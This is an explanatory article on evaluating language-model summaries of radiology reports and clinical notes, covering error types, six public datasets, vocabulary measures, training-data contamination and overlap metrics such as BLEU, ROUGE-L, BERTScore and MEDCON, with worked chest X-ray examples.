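# Evaluating language-model summaries of radiology reports and patient notes: datasets, errors and reliability

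## What a clinical summary is and how it can be wrong

A clinical summary is a short version of a longer medical document or conversation, called the source text. A radiologist ends a page of observations with a two-line conclusion, a ward doctor reduces a day's measurements to a list of problems, and a family doctor condenses a fifteen-minute conversation into a paragraph for the patient's file. A summary is meant to save people from reading the source text, and most of its readers never do, so a mistake in the summary can directly affect a treatment decision.

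Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft many of these texts. Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), in *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, tested models on the four tasks in the table below. The examples in the table are invented.

| Task | Source text | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Findings to impression | "Both lungs are clear. The heart is of normal size. There is a healing fracture of the left sixth rib." | "Healing left sixth rib fracture. Clear lungs." |
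| Patient's message to one question | "My mother is 81 and began a new blood pressure tablet last week. Now she gets dizzy whenever she stands up. My sister thinks it is her ears." | "Can a new blood pressure tablet cause dizziness on standing?" |
| Progress note to problem list | "Day 3 in intensive care. On antibiotics for pneumonia. Creatinine 2.1, from 1.0 on admission." | "Pneumonia; acute kidney injury" |
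| Conversation to assessment and plan | A patient describes three days of earache. The doctor sees a red, bulging eardrum and suggests painkillers, and a second visit if the pain lasts. | "Middle ear infection. Painkillers; return if the pain lasts." |

A radiology report usually has three parts, which *Chatbots in Radiology* describes as the indication (why the patient needed the scan), the findings (what the radiologist observed) and the impression (what the findings add up to). The first task is to write the impression from the findings. For the patient's message, the aim is to write the shortest question that would still lead someone to the right answer. A progress note is a hospital doctor's running record of one patient, often full of unlabelled numbers and dates. In the last task, the assessment is the doctor's view of what is wrong and the plan is what happens next.

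The note in the third row of the table never mentions "kidney injury", but it does report that creatinine doubled within days. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, so this rise means that they have stopped clearing it properly. A correct summary can therefore use words that aren't in the source text, as long as the source text supports their meaning. Deciding whether it does takes medical knowledge, and two doctors can disagree.

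In research, each source text usually comes with a reference summary, written in most cases by a clinician, and researchers compare the model's summary with it.

### How a model writes a summary

A language model writes a summary one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its prompt contains an instruction, the source text and often a few in-context examples, which are sample inputs paired with their summaries. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end. The probabilities depend on both the prompt and the patterns the model learned from other writing in training. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely token. Van Veen and colleagues kept it low because they judged that a summary needs accuracy more than invention.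 The basic process does not check the finished text against the source, though a developer can add such a check afterwards.

Because both influences act on every token, a summary can include details that are typical of that kind of document but missing from the one being summarized. Katherine Goodman, an epidemiologist at the University of Maryland, described a case in the medical journal *JAMA*, which EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* retells. A chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and ChatGPT-4 added "fever" to its summary. Descriptions of pneumonia often mention all three symptoms together, which would make "fever" a likely next word. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, also covering the article, notes that the added word completes an "illness script", the set of features that doctors learn to associate with a disease. The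 mistake is hard to catch because readers also expect fever with chills and a cough.

Repetitive vocabulary may cause similar problems. Reports on thrombectomy, a procedure in which a doctor pulls a clot out of a brain artery, repeatedly name the side of the body and the vessel, and the vessel segments have short, similar codes such as M1, A1 and P2. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* suggests that this makes models more likely to combine the terms wrongly. One model described an artery that the findings never mentioned.

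A length limit can make a summary omit something important. All summarising leaves something out, as Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) point out in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, and how much to leave out depends on who will read the result. Users have good reason to set a limit, because without one a model may produce an output longer than the input, as Van Veen and colleagues observe. But a limit forces the model to rank information and drop whatever ranks lowest first. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) studies this ranking by requesting summaries of different lengths and checking which information remains at each. An unusual detail that matters for a particular patient may well rank low. The ranking can also change between runs. When Goodman ran the same prompt on the same discharge documents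 more than once, the summaries differed in the conditions they listed.

Summaries can also lose words that express doubt, such as "may" or "possibly". In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss several reasons why a model might drop these words when it rewrites a sentence. The model may fall back on confident phrasings that were common in its training data. The later stage of training, in which developers reward the answers that people prefer, may favour decisive wording. Dropping a hedge also shortens the text, though they treat this as at most part of the explanation. None of these is an established cause.

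### One X-ray report and three kinds of error

Suppose that a radiologist writes these findings on a chest X-ray:

> A patchy opacity in the right lower lobe may represent early pneumonia or atelectasis. There is a small right pleural effusion. A 9 mm nodule in the left upper lobe is new since last year's X-ray. The heart is normal in size. There is no pneumothorax.

An opacity is a pale area on the image, and atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung. A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, a nodule is a small rounded spot, and a pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall. A sound summary would be:

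> Possible early pneumonia or atelectasis in the right lower lobe, with a small effusion. New 9 mm nodule in the left upper lobe.

The summary omits the normal heart and the absence of a pneumothorax, which most readers don't need. It still gives the clinician enough information to examine the patient for infection and arrange a CT scan of the nodule.

A hallucination is content in a summary that the source text does not support:

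> Possible early pneumonia or atelectasis in the right lower lobe, with a small effusion **and mild pulmonary oedema**. New 9 mm nodule in the left upper lobe.

Pulmonary oedema is fluid inside the lung itself. It often accompanies effusions in patients with heart failure, so the phrase seems plausible here. A clinician who trusts it might diagnose heart failure and prescribe a drug that removes water from the body, when the patient has an infection and may need fluids.

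Hallucinations include more than invented findings. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of errors, drawn up by physicians, that includes false comparisons and recommendations that go beyond the source text. "Unchanged effusion" would be a false comparison, because the radiologist compared only the nodule with the older image. Asgari and colleagues have separate categories for negations, which contradict the source text ("enlarged heart"), and unsupported causes ("effusion due to pneumonia"). Recommendations are harder to classify. "CT advised" goes beyond these findings, but radiologists often put such advice in an impression, and many clinicians would welcome it.

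An omission is clinically relevant content of the source text that the summary leaves out:

> Possible early pneumonia or atelectasis in the right lower lobe, with a small effusion.

The summary leaves out the nodule. The clinician treats a chest infection, the patient recovers, and nobody orders the scan. If the nodule is an early cancer, it may go on growing until the patient happens to have another X-ray. Every word of the summary is true and it reads well, so a reader without the source text cannot notice the omission. Even if the summary mentions the nodule, leaving out the single word "new" may lead the clinician to assume it is an old one that a colleague has already investigated.

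*CARE* (2026), a proposed safety layer for medical summaries, defines an omission as important content that the summary does not cover. Importance is harder to judge than coverage. If a doctor had just put a line into a large vein near the lung and ordered the X-ray to check that the needle had not punctured the lung, "no pneumothorax" would be the most important sentence in the report. Leaving it out would then be an omission, though it might be acceptable in another case. Van Veen and colleagues similarly note that a gastroenterologist and an oncologist may want different summaries of the same patient.

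A certainty error is a finding that the summary presents as more or less certain, or more or less severe, than the source text does:

> **Early pneumonia** in the right lower lobe, with a small effusion. New 9 mm nodule in the left upper lobe.

Here the clinician may start antibiotics and stop looking. If the opacity is really a collapse behind a blocked airway, the antibiotics do nothing for the blockage, and the search for it starts late. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, put the general point this way: a "possible" diagnosis may call for more imaging, while a definite one may lead to immediate treatment. They sort the phrases that clinicians use into five levels:

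- certain absence ("no evidence of")
- probable presence ("likely", "suggests")
- possible presence ("may represent", "cannot exclude")
- indeterminate ("unclear", "equivocal")
- something still to check, which the writer neither asserts nor denies ("rule out", "query")

The radiologist's "may represent" belongs to the third level. A summary with "likely pneumonia" would move it up to the second, and plain "pneumonia" would fall outside the scale, because none of its five levels covers unhedged statements. Belem and colleagues give a real example from a public collection of X-ray reports. A radiologist offered chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone, and a model's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause.

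A summary can also make a finding seem less certain or more severe than it is in the report. If a definite nodule becomes a "possible nodule", a clinician might repeat the X-ray in a few months even though the nodule's presence was never in doubt. If a smaller effusion becomes a "large effusion", the clinician might send the patient for a drainage procedure, which has its own risks.

### Where the definitions blur

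A strict reader could fairly call "early pneumonia" a hallucination, because the findings do not support a definite diagnosis. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) sorts errors into only two groups, errors of precision (claims that the patient's data do not support) and errors of recall (content that the output misses). An overstated diagnosis would be an error of precision. A separate category is useful in practice because the word "pneumonia" does occur in the source text, so a check that only looks for each of the summary's conditions there would miss the error. Belem and colleagues also treat the expressed certainty of a claim as separate from its truth.

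*Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* relays the objection that "hallucination", a term borrowed from psychiatry, misdescribes what happens inside a model. Critics prefer "confabulation" because a person who confabulates produces wrong details without recognising them as wrong. Van Veen and colleagues keep the word "hallucination" but use it only for newly invented information, and count altered facts and misread ambiguities separately.

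A larger difference is which text the summary has to agree with. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions for patients, defines both omission and hallucination against the reference text, not the source text. In the X-ray example, if the radiologist's own impression were the reference and left out the effusion, a model's summary that mentioned it would contain a "hallucination", even though the radiologist described the fluid in the findings. An error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which text the researchers compared the summary with.

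Errors also differ in severity. Asgari and colleagues call an error major if it could, left uncorrected, change the patient's diagnosis or management, and minor otherwise. All three faulty summaries above contain major errors. Failing to mention that the heart is normal would usually be a minor error.

Researchers can look for such errors in three ways. They can score how closely a model's summary resembles a reference summary. They can compare the summary with the source text, often using a second language model, even where no reference summary exists. Or they can ask clinicians to read and judge the summary.

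## Six public datasets compared by length and vocabulary

Clinical records contain private information, so hospitals rarely publish them, and most studies of summaries rely on a few public collections with patients' names removed. Van Veen and colleagues used six of these collections.

| Dataset | Source text | Samples | Tokens in source text | Tokens in reference summary | Compression ratio | Type–token ratio |
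|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-i | Chest X-ray findings | 3,400 | 52 ± 22 | 14 ± 12 | 3.7 | 0.11 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-ray findings | 128,000 | 75 ± 31 | 22 ± 17 | 3.4 | 0.08 |
| MIMIC-III | CT and MRI findings | 67,000 | 160 ± 83 | 61 ± 45 | 2.6 | 0.09 |
| MeQSum | Patients' messages | 1,200 | 83 ± 67 | 14 ± 6 | 5.9 | 0.21 |
| ProbSum | Progress notes | 755 | 1,013 ± 299 | 23 ± 16 | 44 | 0.15 |
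| ACI-Bench | Doctor–patient conversations | 126 | 1,512 ± 467 | 211 ± 98 | 7.2 | 0.04 |

The token counts are averages, and the number after ± is the spread around them, usually one standard deviation. The compression ratio is the first average divided by the second and does not appear in the study's own table.

The two MIMIC datasets and ProbSum all come from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III is a database of intensive-care records, but in the table the name refers only to its radiology reports. The ProbSum notes come from the same database. Open-i comes from a network of care providers in Indiana, and the MeQSum messages come from people who wrote to the US National Library of Medicine. Medical experts wrote the reference summaries, except in ACI-Bench, where they corrected a model's drafts.

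### Length and compression

A radiology impression is between a quarter and two fifths as long as the findings. A model could copy the abnormal sentences of a CT report, drop the normal ones, and end up near the right length. A ProbSum problem list is about 2% as long as the note, so the model's main task is choosing what to keep. A low omission rate on radiology reports is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on progress notes.

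The figure of 44 needs some caution because it is based on token counts. Balde, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Medical Text Summarization*, note that the tokenisers of the Llama models (the programs that cut text into tokens) treat every digit as a separate token. With such a tokeniser, a note full of laboratory values is much longer in tokens than in words. ACI-Bench has 207 conversations, each with a complete visit note. Van Veen and colleagues kept the 126 whose notes had an "assessment and plan" section and used only that section as the reference summary. ACI-Bench's compression ratio would be lower with the complete note as the reference.

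Lengths also vary a lot around the averages. Open-i impressions average 14 tokens with a spread of 12, which means that many are only a few words long while some run to several lines. The patients' messages vary almost as much.

### Why the type–token ratio falls as a text grows

The type–token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. A "token" here is a whole word, not the word piece that a language model counts. Labbé, Labbé and Savoy (2026), in *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?*, give the example "I saw a man with a saw", which has seven words, five of them different, and so a ratio of about 0.71. The two meanings of "saw" count as one word because the spelling is the same.

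Van Veen and colleagues call the ratio "lexical variance", define it over the entire dataset, and interpret a higher value as less repetition. An earlier version of the study, *Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023), gave the same definition and the same six values.

Comparing the ratios of collections of different sizes is a mistake, because the ratio falls as a text gets longer. In the first X-ray report of a collection most words are new. By the thousandth, "pleural" and "effusion" have appeared hundreds of times, and a report may add no new word at all. Heaps' law describes this growth:

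V = αLᵝ

Here V is the number of different words, L is the number of all words, and α and β are constants that researchers fit to the text. Because β lies between 0 and 1, the vocabulary keeps growing, but more slowly than the text. Dividing both sides by L gives the type–token ratio:

V / L = αLᵝ⁻¹

The exponent is now negative, so the ratio shrinks as L grows. Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2025), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, fitted the law to six collections of more than a billion words each, in English, Spanish and Turkish, and found β between 0.53 and 0.61. At these values, a text ten times as long has a ratio only 34% to 41% as high. Their collection of 41,418 English books contains 2.62 billion words but only 3.1 million different ones, a ratio of 0.0012. The chest X-ray reports in MIMIC-CXR have a published ratio of 0.08, nearly seventy times as high,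 but this does not mean that their vocabulary is richer than that of the books.

### Why the published ratios cannot describe whole datasets

The following check uses the published figures but is not part of the study. MIMIC-CXR has 128,000 reports averaging 75 tokens, or 9.6 million tokens in total. A ratio of 0.08 would require 768,000 different words.

Tokens are shorter than words, so the estimate needs a correction. Balde and colleagues found that medical research abstracts need between 1.21 and 1.46 tokens per word, depending on the tokeniser. At that rate the reports contain 6.6 to 7.9 million words, and the ratio would still imply 530,000 to 630,000 different words. Heaps' law with the exponents above, scaled down from the 2.62 billion words of the book collection, predicts 80,000 to 145,000 different words in a sample of books that long. The chest X-ray reports of a single hospital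 would therefore need four to seven times the vocabulary of an equally long sample of books on every subject. Typing errors add some words to any large collection, but they are very unlikely to add half a million.

Counting tokens instead of words does not explain the ratio of 0.08. A tokeniser's vocabulary is fixed, at about 32,000 tokens for Llama-2 and 151,000 for Qwen2, the largest that Balde and colleagues tested. Even if all 151,000 occurred in the reports, the ratio could not exceed 0.016. The ratio also cannot be an average over single reports, because a 75-token report would then contain only six different words.

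The published ratios fit a calculation on small samples much better. Van Veen and colleagues tested their models on 250 randomly chosen samples from each dataset, and on 100 from ACI-Bench. The next table gives the number of different words that these ratios imply for the whole datasets and for samples of those sizes. It counts only source texts and treats tokens as words, so all its numbers are somewhat too high.

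| Dataset | Tokens, whole dataset | Different words required | Tokens, test sample | Different words required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-i | 177,000 | 19,000 | 13,000 | 1,400 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 9.6 million | 768,000 | 19,000 | 1,500 |
| MIMIC-III | 10.7 million | 965,000 | 40,000 | 3,600 |
| MeQSum | 100,000 | 21,000 | 21,000 | 4,400 |
| ProbSum | 765,000 | 115,000 | 253,000 | 38,000 |
| ACI-Bench | 191,000 | 7,600 | 151,000 | 6,000 |

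A set of 250 chest X-ray reports could plausibly contain about 1,500 different words, and 250 messages from the public could plausibly contain 4,400. The progress notes fit less well. They would need 38,000 different words, which seems possible only if every laboratory value, date and time counts as a separate word. Van Veen and colleagues probably calculated the ratios on their test samples, or on others of similar size, and described them as figures for the entire datasets, but this is an inference. They name a public code repository, which could be used to check this if it includes the script for the calculation.

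Even if the inference is right, the six ratios aren't comparable, because the test samples range from 13,000 to 253,000 tokens. Heaps' law gives a rough correction. The ProbSum sample of progress notes is twelve times as long as the MeQSum sample of patients' messages. If the two had equally varied vocabularies, the extra length alone would give ProbSum a ratio between 0.06 and 0.08, compared with 0.21 for MeQSum. ProbSum's published ratio is 0.15. At equal length, the progress notes would therefore probably have the most varied vocabulary of the six, although the patients' messages rank first in the published table. In a sample as long as MeQSum's, the conversations' ratio would rise from 0.04 to 0.09 or 0.10, about level with Open-i, and the MIMIC-CXR reports would have the lowest ratio instead, at just under 0.08.

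### Comparing vocabularies at equal length

One way to compare the vocabularies of collections of different lengths is to draw the same number of words at random from each, count the different ones, and average the counts over many draws. Labbé and colleagues tried this on transcripts of US presidential debates and found that it overestimates the vocabulary of the longer text. For Donald Trump's part of the first 2024 debate, the expected number of different words was more than 10% too high around the middle of the text. This happens because speakers use many words in clusters, such as the names of countries in answers on foreign policy. A random draw picks a few words from every topic, so it contains more variety than a continuous passage of the same length. Labbé and colleagues corrected for this by separating general vocabulary from words tied to particular topics. They estimated that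 Trump would have used 1,062 different words in a speech as long as Joe Biden's, compared with Biden's 1,193.

A simpler fix for clinical collections is to draw whole documents until the sample reaches the chosen length, which keeps the clusters intact. But a sample of 19,000 tokens would contain about 250 chest X-ray reports or only twelve or thirteen conversations. A dozen conversations cover few diseases, and the result would depend heavily on which ones were drawn, so researchers would have to repeat the draw and report the spread.

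The moving-average type–token ratio avoids sampling. It places a window of fixed length, say 50 words, at the start of the text, calculates the ratio inside it, moves the window along and repeats this to the end. The score is the average over all windows:

MATTR = (TTR₁ + TTR₂ + … + TTRᵂ) / W

TTR₁ is the type–token ratio in the first window, and W is the number of windows. Text length no longer matters, as long as every window has the same size. *Automatic Identification of Alzheimer's Disease using Lexical Features extracted from Language Samples* (2023) includes a variant in which the window is a tenth of the text, so longer texts again have lower ratios because their windows are longer. The average Open-i report has only 52 tokens, so a 50-word window would often run over into the next report.

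A third method, the Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity or MTLD, turns the question round and counts how many words it takes for repetition to set in. The program reads word by word and updates the type–token ratio as it goes. When the ratio has dropped to 0.72, it closes the stretch and starts a new one. If a text of N words contains F such stretches, the average stretch has N / F words. The program does this once forwards and once backwards and takes the mean:

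MTLD = ½ (N / F forwards + N / F backwards)

A higher MTLD score means a more varied vocabulary. The measure is unstable on short texts, and *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of programs that simulate patients with depression, applies it only to conversations with at least 100 tokens from the patient. On average, the source texts in Open-i, MIMIC-CXR and MeQSum are shorter than that. MTLD would suit the progress notes, the conversations and many of the CT and MRI reports.

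Every method requires researchers to decide first what counts as a word. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues removed all numbers and punctuation and ignored capital letters. Labbé and colleagues kept numbers in a standard form and distinguished "US" from "us". Such choices change little in a debate transcript, but they could matter more than the formula in a progress note, where numbers may supply much of the variety.

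### What vocabulary can show about difficulty

Even a fair measure of vocabulary captures only part of what makes a text hard to summarise. In an intensive-care note, creatinine values of 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 count as three different words, and each new date counts as another. "HTN" and "hypertension" count as two words for one disease. These all raise the ratio without adding any medical problems to the note. The numbers do make the note harder to summarise, because a model has to work out which are abnormal, but the ratio doesn't distinguish abnormal values from normal ones.

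Conversations have the opposite bias. Speech contains more pronouns and verbs than writing, as Labbé and colleagues point out, and people at a doctor's appointment also greet each other, agree and repeat themselves, all of which lowers the ratio. A lower ratio doesn't make a conversation easier to summarize, since the model still has to find the one sentence in which the doctor changes a dose. ACI-Bench looks like the easiest of the six datasets by its published ratio but the hardest by length.

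A low ratio can even go with a particular kind of mistake, as with the easily confused vessel codes in the thrombectomy reports.

The ratio also doesn't measure how evenly a text uses its words. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues show this with ten-letter texts made from the same two letters. One uses each letter five times and another uses one letter nine times, but both have a ratio of 0.2. Similarly, a collection of mostly normal X-ray reports with a few rare findings can have the same ratio as one in which the findings are spread evenly. The first collection is the harder test of whether a model notices the rare findings.

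Balde and colleagues measured the difficulty of individual samples rather than whole datasets. One of their measures is the share of medical words that the tokeniser breaks into more than three pieces. Llama-2's tokeniser, for example, splits "cardiomyopathy" into six. Another is the share of words in the reference summary that are missing from the source text, such as the name of a disease that the reader has to infer. In three of their test collections, that share was between 41% and 47%. The models' summaries were significantly worse on the tenth of samples with the highest values than they were overall.

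Their tests used summaries of research abstracts and open models with seven or eight billion parameters, so the size of the effect on hospital notes and on today's largest models is unknown. Still, the approach suits clinical text better than one ratio per dataset. For example, the progress note in the first section's table, whose summary includes a kidney injury that isn't in the note, would score high on the second measure.

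### Vocabulary and the type of model

Van Veen and colleagues used their ratios to explain a difference between two types of model. A sequence-to-sequence model has one part that reads the whole input and another that writes the output, and developers usually train it on pairs of texts, such as a document and its summary. An autoregressive model typically has only the writing part. It continues the text of the prompt, and developers can train it on any text. Both types write one token at a time, although only the second is called autoregressive.

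Among the open models in the study, the sequence-to-sequence models FLAN-T5 and FLAN-UL2 did better than the autoregressive Llama-2 and Vicuna on radiology reports, but worse on patients' questions and progress notes. The questions and notes had higher type–token ratios and a less uniform format. Van Veen and colleagues therefore hypothesised that autoregressive models may have an advantage as the data become more varied and complex.

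Six datasets can't establish that vocabulary explains why the sequence-to-sequence models did better on some of them. The three on which they did better are all radiology reports, short texts that specialists write in a fairly fixed form. The other two are messages from the public and notes from intensive care. Any other feature that separates radiology reports from the rest would explain the result as well as vocabulary does, and the format alone might be enough. The vocabulary figures are also doubtful, for the reasons above.

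Length also complicates the comparison. FLAN-T5 accepts at most 512 tokens, and the average progress note is twice as long. FLAN-UL2 and Vicuna accept 2,048 tokens, enough for an average note but not for an example note as well. Llama-2 accepts 4,096 and had room for at least one example. ACI-Bench might have helped separate the explanations, since its vocabulary is about as repetitive as that of the chest X-ray reports and its form is loose, but its average conversation is three times FLAN-T5's limit. Two models of each type are also a small sample, and these four differ in training and in size, from 2.7 billion to 20 billion parameters.

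A better experiment would change only the vocabulary. Researchers could give the same models the same notes twice, once as written and once with every number replaced by a placeholder, or they could compare repetitive and varied reports of equal length within one dataset. Nearly all large general-purpose models are now autoregressive, so the answer would make little difference to a hospital choosing a product.

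### How many examples fit into a prompt

The length of the source texts also limited how many in-context examples a model could be given. These examples use up part of the model's context length, the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Van Veen and colleagues started with one example and kept doubling the number, stopping before more than 1% of the test samples became too long for the model. An average Open-i example, findings and impression together, takes 66 tokens, so almost 500 fit in GPT-4's context length, which was 32,768 tokens at the time. An ACI-Bench example takes 1,723 tokens, so about 18 would fit.

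The models therefore had far more examples to work from on some datasets than on others. Even a single example improved the results considerably in almost all cases, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 outperformed the other models once they had enough examples. A lower score on conversations than on X-ray reports could reflect harder texts, fewer examples, or both.

Van Veen and colleagues mention that GPT-4's context length grew to 128,000 tokens soon after their experiments, enough for about 73 ACI-Bench examples, and some later models accept a million tokens. ACI-Bench now has too few examples to fill that space, because setting aside 100 of its 126 conversations for testing left only 26 as possible examples. Context length still matters for source texts that cover a whole hospital stay, and for hospitals that run a model on their own computers, where long prompts need more memory.

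### One hospital and one language

Van Veen and colleagues' choice of data was common. In *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies from 2019 to June 2024, including Van Veen and colleagues' study. Seventeen (57%) worked on radiology reports. Fifteen (50%) used MIMIC data, and eight used the Indiana chest X-ray collection, the source of Open-i. Twenty-six (87%) used English text, three Chinese and one German.

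Bednarczyk and colleagues suspect that the availability of data has shaped this research more than clinical needs have. Intensive-care patients are a small share of all patients, and they consider it debatable whether radiologists need a program that writes the impression. With only a few public collections, researchers also can't see how writing styles and working habits differ between hospitals. Only two of the 30 studies tested a model on data outside its training collection, and both relied on automatic scores alone. Four of the 30 reported anything about the patients' sex, age or ethnicity.

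The reviewers searched for peer-reviewed work in English, French, Spanish or German, which probably raised the share of English data in these percentages. In 23 studies, they inferred the language from the dataset. Their search ended in June 2024, before many of the newer studies. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for MIMIC-IV Clinical Note Summarization*, from November 2025, still uses data from the same Boston hospital, though from a newer database.

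Good results on MIMIC data show that a model can handle the abbreviations, templates and patients of one hospital. There is little published evidence on how well models work at clinics elsewhere that use different templates or write notes in another language.

### Test data in the training data

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of internet text, which may include public test datasets and their reference summaries. A model trained on a reference summary may reproduce its wording and so score higher for similarity to the reference, though it would do no better on a new patient. Van Veen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the developer can check for this overlap in proprietary models such as GPT-4.

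The risk differs between the datasets. MIMIC-CXR, MIMIC-III and ProbSum are available only through PhysioNet, a research archive whose users must sign an agreement, though Van Veen and colleagues warn that this does not rule out leaks. The agreement forbids users to pass the data to outside AI services such as OpenAI's API. Bednarczyk and colleagues found three studies that used MIMIC data with proprietary models. Van Veen and colleagues reported using Microsoft's Azure version of OpenAI's models, and the other two teams reported using OpenAI's own API.

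Open-i, MeQSum and ACI-Bench are open to anyone. Van Veen and colleagues also put processed versions of all three in their public code repository, which makes the study easier to repeat but gives developers of later models another source of the data. A 2026 model is therefore more likely than the 2023 models to have been trained on these datasets, and any improvement on them since then may partly reflect memorization. Van Veen and colleagues recommend confirming results on a hospital's internal records where possible. Records that have never left the hospital are also the least likely to be in a model's training data.

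## Scoring a summary against a reference summary

The quickest way to test a summary is to have a program score how closely it resembles a reference summary. These scores, called overlap metrics, run from 0 to 1, though many studies multiply them by 100. Once the references exist, the scoring doesn't require a doctor, so researchers can compare dozens of models and prompts on thousands of summaries. Of the 30 studies that Bednarczyk and colleagues reviewed, 10 used only automatic scores, 16 combined them with human ratings, and four used only human ratings.

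Van Veen and colleagues used four metrics, BLEU, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and MEDCON. The examples below all use the same invented reference, the conclusion of a chest X-ray report:

> Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax.

### How each score works

Researchers introduced BLEU in 2002 to test machine translation. The program splits both texts into runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words. For each run length it calculates a precision, the share of the summary's runs that also occur in the reference. A repeated run counts only as often as the reference contains it. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty (BP):

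BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

Here c is the number of words in the summary and r is the number in the reference. Without the penalty, a summary could score well with only a few words that are likely to appear in the reference.

The summary "Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." gives the wrong side, where the reference has "left". Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the reference contains five of the summary's six single words, three of its five word pairs, two of its four triples and one of its three four-word runs. The product of these fractions is 1/12, and its fourth root is 0.54. The summary and reference are the same length, so there is no length penalty.

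A summary that shares no run of four words with the reference gets a BLEU score of 0, because one of the factors in the score is zero. The original BLEU method adds up the counts over a whole test set, where this rarely happens. It happens often with single short summaries, and some programs replace the zeros with small positive numbers. Two studies may therefore report different BLEU scores for identical texts.

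ROUGE-L, from 2004, uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. Dividing its length by the number of words in the summary, m, gives the precision. Dividing it by the number of words in the reference, n, gives the recall, the share of the reference that the summary recovers. The usual version of ROUGE-L combines the two:

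P = LCS / m, R = LCS / n

ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R) = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

BERTScore uses degrees of similarity instead of exact matches. BERT, a language model from 2018, turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the token and on the words around it. Tokens with similar uses tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures this, and it is 1 when the directions are the same. The program finds the best match for every token and averages:

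P = average, over the summary's tokens, of the highest cosine with any token of the reference

R = average, over the reference's tokens, of the highest cosine with any token of the summary

BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

"Little" can therefore count as a near match for "small". But "left" and "right" also occur in the same kinds of sentence, so their vectors are probably close. If their cosine similarity were 0.8 and the other five words matched perfectly, the summary with the wrong side would have a BERTScore of 5.8/6, or 0.97.

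BERTScores also tend to lie close together. In one test on Open-i chest X-ray reports, Van Veen and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 either as a medical expert or as a wizard in Middle Earth. Switching from the expert prompt to the wizard prompt lowered BLEU from 11.1 to 4.3 and ROUGE-L from 35.5 to 27.8, but BERTScore only from 90.5 to 89.7. A gap of one point can therefore mean much more in BERTScore than in ROUGE-L.

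MEDCON, which comes from the ACI-Bench project, compares medical concepts. A program called QuickUMLS looks up the phrases of each text in the UMLS, a large medical thesaurus that groups different names for the same thing. The score is then:

MEDCON = 2 × shared concepts / (concepts in the summary + concepts in the reference)

Van Veen and colleagues counted only concepts from six UMLS groups: anatomy, drugs and other chemicals, devices, disorders, genes, and phenomena and physiology. Procedures are a separate group that they did not count, so a summary could leave out a recommended CT scan without lowering its MEDCON score.

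The example reference contains two disorders, pleural effusion and pneumothorax. The wrong-side summary contains the same two, so its MEDCON score would be a perfect 1 if the program does not extract the side as part of the concept.

### Six summaries of the same X-ray

The next table gives ROUGE-L and BLEU for six summaries, with no adjustment for zeros.

| Summary | Difference from the reference | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
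|---|---|---|---|
| Possible small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. | Certainty error | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Small left pleural effusion. Pneumothorax. | "No" is missing | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. | Wrong side | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| No pneumothorax. | Effusion omitted | 0.50 | 0 |
| Minor effusion on the left, no pneumothorax. | None, reworded | 0.46 | 0 |
| Little fluid around the left lung, no collapsed lung. | None, in lay words | 0.27 | 0 |

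ROUGE-L here is twice the number of words that the summary and the reference share in the same order, divided by the total number of words in both. The wrong-side summary and the reference have six words each and share five, so the score is 2 × 5 / (6 + 6) = 0.83. "No pneumothorax." has two words, both shared, and scores 2 × 2 / (2 + 6) = 0.50. The lay version has nine words and shares only "left" and "no", so it scores 2 × 2 / (9 + 6) = 0.27.

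Side, negation and certainty each depend on a single word, so an error in any of them lowers the score only slightly. The three summaries with such errors all score higher than the two correct rewordings. Yet a doctor who believes the second summary might put a drain into the chest of a patient who has no pneumothorax. With the same proviso as before, MEDCON would give all three a perfect score, because "no" and "possible" are not disorders.

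The omission scores lower because the missing phrase makes up four of the reference's six words. ROUGE-L depends on how many words are missing, not on what they mean. A summary that reported the effusion but left out "No pneumothorax." would score 0.80, even if a pneumothorax was the doctor's main concern.

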